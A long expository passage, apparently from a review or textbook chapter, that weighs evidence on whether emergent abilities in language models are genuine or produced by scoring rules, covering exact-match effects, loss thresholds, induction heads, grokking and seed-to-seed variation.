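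In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that emergent abilities are notable because the people who train a model do not explicitly specify them. This is close to Chalmers's definition 6, but it applies equally to abilities that improve smoothly, so it gives no reason to single out sudden gains.

### How exact-match scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p. If errors in different tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

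accuracy ≈ p^L.

For an answer of five tokens, accuracy is 3 per cent when p = 0.5, 33 per cent when p = 0.8, 59 per cent when p = 0.9 and 95 per cent when p = 0.99. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 therefore adds only 3 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds 67.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability of the correct token, so p = e^(−loss), and the accuracy on an answer of L tokens is about e^(−L × loss). The table shows an invented family of models on a five-token answer, where every tenfold increase in size halves the loss per token.

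| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row, while exact-match accuracy barely moves at first. A test of 100 questions would probably give the smallest model a score of zero and the next one about 2 per cent. If nobody had trained the models with 10 and 100 billion parameters, the published scores would be roughly 0, 2 and 61 per cent, which would look like a dramatic jump. Schaeffer and colleagues name all three causes of this apparent jump: a scoring rule that distorts small gains, too few questions to detect small models' successes,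 and too few large models.

They acknowledge that errors are not independent, so the formula's estimate of accuracy can be far off. If each of five tokens is right 90 per cent of the time, the share of fully correct answers is 90 per cent when all the errors fall in the same answers and 50 per cent when no answer contains more than one. Errors in addition may well cluster, since a model that misaligns the columns is likely to get several digits wrong at once. In that case accuracy on whole answers would follow the per-token accuracy p more closely than the formula suggests, and exact-match scoring would explain less of the jump.

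### Three tests of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models that the public could then query, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

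They also generated more test questions to measure very low accuracies. Even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the small models were already learning something about arithmetic, but not that they could do it. A random guess at a four-digit answer is right about once in 10,000 tries, so a model that is right once in 1,000 tries does ten times better than chance but still gets almost every answer wrong.

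Four models can't establish that a curve is smooth. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next one, and a curve with a sharp bend at 50 billion parameters could pass through all four points. Both sides of the dispute have this problem, since Wei and colleagues found jumps in model families with equally wide gaps in size.

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at which BIG-Bench scoring rules produce jumps. They used the emergence score from the original BIG-Bench paper, which is essentially the total change in performance divided by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. If five models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 per cent, the typical step is 1 and the emergence score is 60. If they score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 per cent, the typical step is 15 and the emergence score is 4.

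Model scores showed signs of emergence by this measure under at most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring rules in BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. Over 92 per cent of them appeared under two rules: exact match and multiple-choice grading, which gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

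These counts fit the scoring explanation, but they are weaker evidence for it than they appear. If BIG-Bench used those two rules for most of its tasks, most of the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. A better test would compare the share of tasks under each rule that show a jump. Rescoring the same outputs avoids this problem, and Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA because its BIG-Bench outputs are public. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors in the model's probabilities.

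They also warn that a few impressive curves could arise by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which allows some 88,000 combinations (they put the figure at about a million). The number of combinations is a reason to distrust any single striking graph, but it can't easily explain why several families improved on the same arithmetic test.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to image recognition, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks on three tasks, and performance improved smoothly with size by ordinary measures. They then chose stricter measures that produced jumps. For example, networks that classify handwritten characters improved steadily when scored one character at a time, but seemed to show an emergent ability when given credit only for getting a whole sequence right. For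 another task, they counted a reconstructed photograph as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

This shows that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that scoring created any particular jump in a language model. In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they deny claiming that language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

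### Partial credit and multiple choice

Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring by exact match could make gradual improvement look like emergence. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped. In all six, the loss on the correct answers fell as the models grew, even while accuracy stayed near chance. They still did not think that scoring fully explained the jumps, and gave two reasons.

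One reason was that jumps remained when they gave partial credit. They rescored three tasks that require written answers, using every measure BIG-Bench provided, and found a jump each time. These measures included BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words and phrases shared with the correct answer. However, in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a version of ROUGE both changed sharply after small changes in the error rate. BLEU can also give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because its score depends partly on matching runs of four words. A jump under these measures is therefore weak evidence against the scoring explanation.

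The other, better reason was that models' scores also jump on multiple-choice tests. When the answer is a single letter, the formula p^L can't explain the jump, because the model doesn't have to get a long sequence of tokens right.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that multiple-choice grading is discontinuous. If there are two options and a model raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. But a test averages over many questions, and the model doesn't pass 0.5 on all of them at once. Suppose that a model's preference for the right option varies across questions in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. As the average preference rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the score rises from 50 per cent to 54, 58, 69 and 84 per cent. The score starts to rise as soon as the average preference does.

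Chance-level scores across a wide range of model sizes on a large multiple-choice test suggest that the models can't tell right options from wrong ones. On a small test, the same result might be very weak evidence. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined has only 32 questions, so the score of a model that guesses between two options has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and a real improvement from 50 to 58 per cent could easily go unnoticed.

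Wei and colleagues examined the probabilities that models gave to both correct and incorrect options. They found that both rose together as models grew, because larger models made fewer extreme predictions. The two probabilities diverged only beyond a certain size, where accuracy also rose. Below that size, the loss fell smoothly, but much of this improvement came from learning how confident to be rather than which option was correct.

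### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes the most thorough case that some flat stretches are real. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same text, tokenization and design, but varied the number of parameters and the amount of training. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Du and colleagues tested them at regular intervals during training on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. The other 28 models were smaller and trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

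One study plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. Models of different sizes then fell on the same curve, so a small model that had trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. Plotting the same scores against compute gave separate curves for different sizes on most tests.

Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. These were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar collection of Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. None of the 28 smaller models did much better than guessing on any of the four.

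Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and rose after that. The Brier score improved before the threshold, as it had for LaMDA, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement doesn't count. For a question with C options, the Brier score is

(q₁ − y₁)² + … + (q_C − y_C)²,

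where q is the probability the model gives to an option and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Consider a model that answers A with certainty to every four-option question. It scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5. A second model gives each option a probability of 0.25 and always scores 0.75. The second model has halved its Brier score without learning anything about the questions.

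They therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing, and none of their models beat it before the threshold. They apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the jump had vanished. They assume that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, and on that assumption only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. This is a strong reply, because a curve can be smooth even when most of the models on it do no better than guessing.

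The threshold in loss also explains why an ability could appear at a particular size. If the amount of training data is fixed, the loss follows a scaling law such as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. For example, if L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 1 billion and α is 0.3, the loss reaches 2.2 at about 10 billion parameters. Smaller models would stay at chance on MMLU. The numbers are invented, but they show how a smooth law for the loss can go together with an ability that small models lack.

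Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually. This supports the claim that models with a higher loss lack some abilities, and that extrapolating from their flat scores would give a bad forecast. But because the climb was gradual, the finding doesn't support the idea that a slightly larger model suddenly acquires the whole ability.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker for the mathematical problems, which require many steps to be right. Exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch there, because the continuous measures were applied only to the two multiple-choice tests. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests have a threshold because they are harder than the others, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why exam questions and word problems have the same threshold. They also note that a reading test in a similar multiple-choice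 format improved from the start, which counts against the idea that the models were merely learning the format.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to their experiment, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens. They also could not check for the threshold in two other well-known model families, Pythia and LLaMA. The largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released the partly trained models needed for the check.

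### Choosing the smooth measure in advance

A measure that improves smoothly is useful to a forecaster only if it predicts something people care about. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a LessWrong discussion with the same title as the paper, quotes an older complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity (another way of expressing the loss) on a standard collection of text. People were struck by what GPT-3 could write, which they could not predict from its loss.

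Many practical tasks are also all or nothing. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails or goes to the wrong account, so exact match is the right way to score it. If a score measures what the user needs, calling a jump in it a mirage would be misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on human preferences.

The smooth measure can still help a forecaster who knows how to convert it into the score that matters. Suppose that three small models get 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the digits right in five-digit answers, and that errors are independent. Their exact-match scores are about 0, 1 and 8 per cent. A straight line through the last two scores predicts 15 per cent for the next model. A forecaster who instead expects the next model to get 80 per cent of digits right, and raises that to the fifth power, predicts 33 per cent. If digit accuracy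 does keep rising in even steps, the second forecast is right and the forecaster will have expected the jump.

But that forecaster had to choose digit accuracy before seeing the large model, trust that it would keep rising, and know how errors combine. Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance after the jumps were already well known. Wei and colleagues also had a smooth measure, the loss on each task, but reported that they could not use it to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the rescoring did not fully dispel the notion of emergence. In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues returned to the question of why such scores are hard to predict.

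The rescoring therefore changes whether a gain counts as unexpected only for observers who had the better measure. Someone in 2020 who saw only exact-match scores near zero still had little reason to expect a model that could do addition.

### What changes along with size

A comparison of finished models would be most informative if they differed only in size. The GPT-3 family comes fairly close, since all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, but other families do not. Wei and colleagues report that the LaMDA model with 29 billion parameters trained on 132 billion tokens, while the next larger one, with about 69 billion parameters, trained on 292 billion. LaMDA's arithmetic improved between these two models, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement. The largest Chinchilla model had about ten times as many parameters as the next largest and trained on nearly seven times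 as much text.

Earlier comparisons have the same weakness. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) presents GPT-2's writing of long, coherent passages as a new kind of ability that came from scale. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters and ten times the data of its predecessor. Comparing the two models can show that scaling up worked, but not which increase mattered.

Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret because the training methods also differ. Du and colleagues mention that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data. A graph that combined the two families would show ability falling as size increased.

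It is also very easy to find a threshold when a family has only a few models. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, tested four models on puzzles that require combining facts from different documents. When three copies of a model worked together, LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters solved 12 of 15 puzzles and the older LLaMA-2 with 13 billion solved 3. Steele and Katz then fitted an S-shaped curve to results from three of their own model sizes and one from earlier work, and estimated a threshold of about 50 billion parameters. They call this estimate "highly speculative", which is fair because the curve has four adjustable constants, as many as there are data points, so the fit tests almost nothing.

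Outside researchers have limited access to the models and data they need to check these results. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they had to rely on published results for some of the best-known jumps. For many of the most capable recent models, companies don't publish the number of parameters or the training compute, so outsiders can't plot ability against scale. Much of the debate therefore still relies on models from 2020 to 2022, which are weak by current standards but better documented. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

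Most points on these graphs come from a single training run, because a second run of a large model would cost as much as the first. This matters if the random seed affects whether a model learns a skill. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that continuous scoring smooths out some jumps but that others persist, some of them as bimodal results across seeds. Suppose that a model with 10 billion parameters learns to add in 30 per cent of runs, and one with 100 billion learns in 90 per cent. If a developer trains one of each, there is a 63 per cent chance that the small model fails and the large one succeeds. The graph would then show that only the large model can add, although the small one could have learned with a different seed.

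## Controlled training experiments

Researchers can train a small model hundreds of times with different random seeds and save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, throughout each run. This lets them see how an ability develops during a run and how much runs of the same model size differ, which a graph with one finished model per size can't show.

### Induction heads

Transformers use attention heads to move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to every token so far and brings in information mainly from those with the largest weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

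Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two attention heads in different layers can together continue it. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". The second, called an induction head, starts from the final "cat", finds the token that followed "cat" last time, and makes "sat" more probable as the next token. An induction head can continue any repeated sequence, even one of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on which words usually go together in the training data.

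Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, every model with more than one layer formed induction heads and, in the same short period, acquired most of its ability to use context. This change is visible as a bump in the training loss.

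The models with two or more layers all improved abruptly before training ended, so the only jump with scale is between one layer and two.

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer's design so that the heads formed at a different time, and the improvement shifted to the same time. When they disabled the heads in small trained models, in-context learning fell greatly. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they call their overall case circumstantial.

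Later experiments on very small models support the causal claim. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a transformer first learned to choose at random between the two labels in its prompt, then suddenly reached 99.99 per cent accuracy as induction heads formed in its second layer. Cutting the first layer's direct route to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a minimal model. Three of them grow large and together make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the loss fell in much the same way and slightly sooner.

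The two heads may form abruptly because each is of little use without the other. The earlier head's record of the previous token helps only if the later head reads it, and the later head depends on that record. Deep linear networks plateau for a similar reason, but attention isn't linear, so the exact formula for them doesn't apply here.

### Grokking

An induction head improves predictions on the training text itself. A network can also fit its training examples perfectly and only much later start to get new examples right. This delayed improvement is called grokking, after the paper *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022).

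One of their tasks was division modulo 97. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round to 0, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 49 comes after 48. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 possible equations.

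The network got nearly all the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of solving equations it had not trained on until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The delay is striking whether the steps are plotted on a logarithmic or a linear axis. The final rise looks brief on a logarithmic axis but less sudden on a linear one, where it could fill up to nine-tenths of the run.

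The length of the delay depends on choices unrelated to division. With more training equations, performance on old and new equations improved together. Power and colleagues also tested a task that involved combining rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on only 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, removing a further 1 per cent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks where it normally occurs. A late jump therefore reflects the training set-up as much as the difficulty of the skill.

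### Progress inside the network before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network was doing while its test score did not change. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, then reconstructed its method from the trained weights.

The method resembles adding hours on a clock. Imagine a dial with 113 marks, on which each number is an angle. The network turns a and b into sines and cosines of their angles, then combines them with the school identity

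cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w is 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers wrap round the dial. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

A single frequency would barely separate neighbouring answers. With k = 1, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

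Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. A few waves predict the output without the individual weights, which is close to the compact internal description that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence.

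The researchers trained the network to add, so its ability to add was no surprise. Nobody chose the trigonometric method it used, so under Chalmers's definition 6 only the method is emergent.

Because they knew the method, the researchers could track it through training with two new measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training pairs.

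| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | What changes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | High | The network fits the training pairs without the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Still high | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Falls suddenly | Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers |

So for about 8,000 epochs, the general method was developing while the test loss stayed flat, because the memorised answers were still interfering with it. The test loss fell only once weight decay, which favours the method that needs smaller weights, had begun to remove the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar three-stage account of two-layer networks, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies the network doesn't need.

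Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual "rather than being a sudden shift". That is true of the mechanism, but the test loss, which a user of the network would care about, did drop suddenly. The researchers also could not have used their measures to predict the drop, because calculating them required the five frequencies, which they found by examining the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when the drop will come.

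Their explanation may also not cover every case. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar restraint, but Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for their million-step run. The noise from training on random batches may have had an effect similar to weight decay in that run. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later researchers found that different training settings could lead networks to learn qualitatively different methods for the same task.

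### How all-or-nothing skills add up to a smooth loss

If networks learn many skills abruptly, the smooth scaling law for the loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is an average over a great many small jumps. They make three assumptions. Prediction depends on separate skills, which they call quanta, and a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Models learn the most useful skills first. And the frequency with which the text calls for each skill follows a power law, so that skill number k is useful on a share of tokens

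pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant.

Suppose each token depends on one skill, and the loss on a token is 1 if the model lacks that skill and 0 if the model has it. The average loss is then the share of tokens whose skill the model lacks. After the model has learned the first n skills, that share is approximately proportional to n^(−α), which is a power law.

The table shows the calculation for α = 1. The first skill covers 61 per cent of tokens, the second 15 per cent, the third 7 per cent and the tenth 0.6 per cent.

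| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need skill 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0 |

Each successive doubling of the number of skills comes closer to halving the average loss, so the curve is nearly straight on logarithmic axes. Skill 10 goes from entirely absent to entirely present, but learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.006. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to model size, so the same power law holds for model size.

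Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that meets these assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one the network must determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd number of ones. Some subtasks appear far more often than others. As the researchers widened the network or gave it more data, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. Results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, and they suspected that the starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

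The theory fits real text less well. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for the Pythia models, a public family trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss fell at one particular model size, as the theory predicts. On most it improved at several sizes, which the theory can explain only if those tokens depend on several skills. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights each would change in training, as a rough guide to which skills the smallest model was using. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, against the predicted −1.08. This is weak support for the theory, since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

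They say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and acknowledge that a smooth process might explain language models more simply. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic premises, but its model suggests that networks learn the pieces gradually and in parallel. Even so, the arithmetic in the table shows that a smooth overall loss doesn't justify the common inference that each ability improves smoothly, because the loss would look much the same if each ability improved suddenly.

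Their token-by-token evidence also came from only one run at each size. They point out that an apparent jump on one token could be noise, and that several runs with different seeds would be a better test.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, ran that kind of test on other tasks. For one task, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They made the task easier by having the models write the answer backwards and by labelling each digit's position. At each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in the random seed.

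At many sizes, some models got most of the 40-digit sums right and others almost none, with few in between. As the models got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the mean over all 200 rose much more smoothly. The share of runs that scored above 20 per cent also rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs, apart from a sharp change between two layers and three.

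That change is a real threshold. The smallest models all failed, and the cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers in one series and at a width of two attention heads in another. Zhao and colleagues interpret these as the minimum sizes the skill requires. But most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

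In a second task, models trained to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers had to continue to 60. Every one-layer model failed, however wide, although all counted almost perfectly at the lengths used in training. With four layers, widening the models at first lowered the mean score and then raised it again. The mean fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving as width increased.

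These results concern problems longer than any in the training data, where several methods can fit the examples equally well. An experiment on English questions shows this more clearly. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the examples fitted both moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Other sentences in the training data provided hints, and 90 per cent of those favoured moving the main auxiliary.

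Across 80 seeds, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule completely. The six-layer models that succeeded and those that failed had the same design, objective and training text, so even someone who knew these exactly could at best have given a probability that a particular run would learn the right rule. This bears on Havlík's argument from sensitivity, because in these tasks the random seed affects whether the model has the ability as well as what its weights are. Such sensitivity still doesn't rule out a shortcut.

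### A smooth mean and a typical run that jumps

A small calculation shows how gradual changes in probability can produce a jump. Suppose that a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed run 2 per cent, and that larger models succeed more often. If p is the probability of success, the mean score is

90p + 2(1 − p).

| Model size | Probability of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
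| Small | 0.2 | 20% | 2% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 37% | 2% |
| Large | 0.6 | 55% | 90% |
| Very large | 0.8 | 72% | 90% |

The mean rises by about 18 points at each step. The most common score stays at 2 per cent and then jumps to 90 between the medium and large models only because p passes one half.

A developer who trains one model of each size sees only four draws, not the values in either column. In 54 per cent of cases, the draws show a single clean jump, which may come at any of the three steps. In another 39 per cent, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Two developers using identical methods could therefore publish different graphs, and each might try to explain their own by model size.

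From their own data on the counting task, Zhao and colleagues could draw a curve that jumped or one that rose almost in a straight line, depending on which seeds they chose. These curves are the extremes from 250 seeds, so they show what is possible rather than typical. Sharing a seed number also doesn't meaningfully connect models of different sizes, because they have different numbers of weights to initialize.

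### Restarted language models on MMLU

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset two public Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In each model, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. Then they trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They describe 80 such restarts for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

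When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, their scores formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or more. With over 20 per cent, all 80 smaller models scored around the level of guessing or higher. The larger model consistently did so when MMLU questions made up only 10 per cent of the mixture.

A score near zero on a four-option test is well below the 25% expected from guessing. These models scored that low because they failed to give valid answers, so the two clusters mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that hadn't. The result is a poor match for the jump that Wei and colleagues reported on MMLU, where the smaller models scored at chance. It shows that restarts can vary greatly in whether they relearn a simple format, but not that only some runs acquire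 knowledge of law or history.

### When skills appear during training

Restarts can't show what happens in a complete pretraining run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models that other researchers had pretrained from scratch. The models have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size has ten complete runs with different starting weights, and each run has 154 checkpoints.

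In one test, the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model passes if "9" is its most probable next token. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the first checkpoint at which each model passed. Some of the smaller models never did, while all ten runs passed at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size first passed at widely different points in training, but larger models passed earlier on average. The researchers found the same trend on three other skills: repeating a word seen earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

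This pattern can make abrupt learning during training appear as a jump with scale, because all the runs stop after 143,000 steps, when more of the small models than the large ones still lack the skill. However, the success rates are imprecise because there are only ten runs per size. A true rate of 40 per cent has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

The improvement was also abrupt by a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token, which stayed very small and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous, but even that rise would take less than 1 per cent of the run.

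Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what had changed. They compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one just before it, in four steps:

1. Give the prompt to the later checkpoint and record the attention pattern of each head.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replace one head's attention pattern with the later version. All the other weights stay as they were.
3. Repeat this for every head, and rank the heads by how much the replacement raises the probability of the right answer.
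4. Replace the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

The replacement closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could therefore already do much of the remaining work, and mostly lacked the ability to find the relevant tokens. In the counting test, one of the new patterns linked each token to the one before it and another picked out the token to copy, much like the pair that forms an induction head.

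The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result, which favours finding an effect. When they compared different copying prompts in the largest models, the sets of top heads overlapped by 23 per cent on average, against about 5 per cent for heads chosen at random. In one run the overlap was barely above chance. The models therefore use some of the same heads for different prompts, but many of the heads differ.

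### Why attention patterns can be slow to form

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks in which they knew what the attention heads should attend to. In one, a network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped when the network learned which input bits determined one of the outputs. When they nudged the attention towards the correct bits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

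The other task used cellular automata, relatives of the Game of Life in which a row of coloured cells changes step by step. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The network had to infer from earlier rows which of 256 rules applied, then predict the following cells. It learned easily with short rows, but the initial plateau in training lengthened as the rows did, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps. Longer rows made the three relevant cells harder to find, though the rules were no harder to apply. When the network was steered towards those cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

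Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, up to a limit that depended on how much each head could store. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a network with more heads is likely to find one sooner. This would explain why larger Pythia models learn earlier, but it is still a hypothesis because those models also differ in other ways.

### What changes in the dispute over scoring

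These experiments show that scoring rules, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for many jumps, aren't always the cause. In the Pythia models, the probability of the correct token jumped, although this measure reflects any improvement, however small. Zhao and colleagues found that their results stayed bimodal when they used loss instead of accuracy. On MMLU, loss separated clusters that were not visible in accuracy.

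Their evidence from addition is weaker than it looks. They measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, because errors are rare and averaging over the whole answer would obscure them. This measure is continuous, but a continuous measure can still rise very steeply, as p^L does. The objection doesn't apply to the MMLU and grammar experiments, where they used the ordinary loss and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster.

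A model may be large enough to learn a skill and still fail to learn it, and greater size may mainly raise the chance of success. The 40-digit sums do require a minimum model size, but it is smaller than the size at which most training runs succeed. The claim that abilities arrive at a particular size therefore also needs revision.

Neither finding shows what caused the jumps that Wei and colleagues plotted. None of these experiments trained several copies of GPT-3, LaMDA or PaLM. The largest models with full repeated runs have 410 million parameters, about one thirtieth of the size at which GPT-3 began to do arithmetic. The spread between seeds might be smaller in large models, because they could have many more ways to reach the same skill, but it might persist for harder skills that large models can only just learn.

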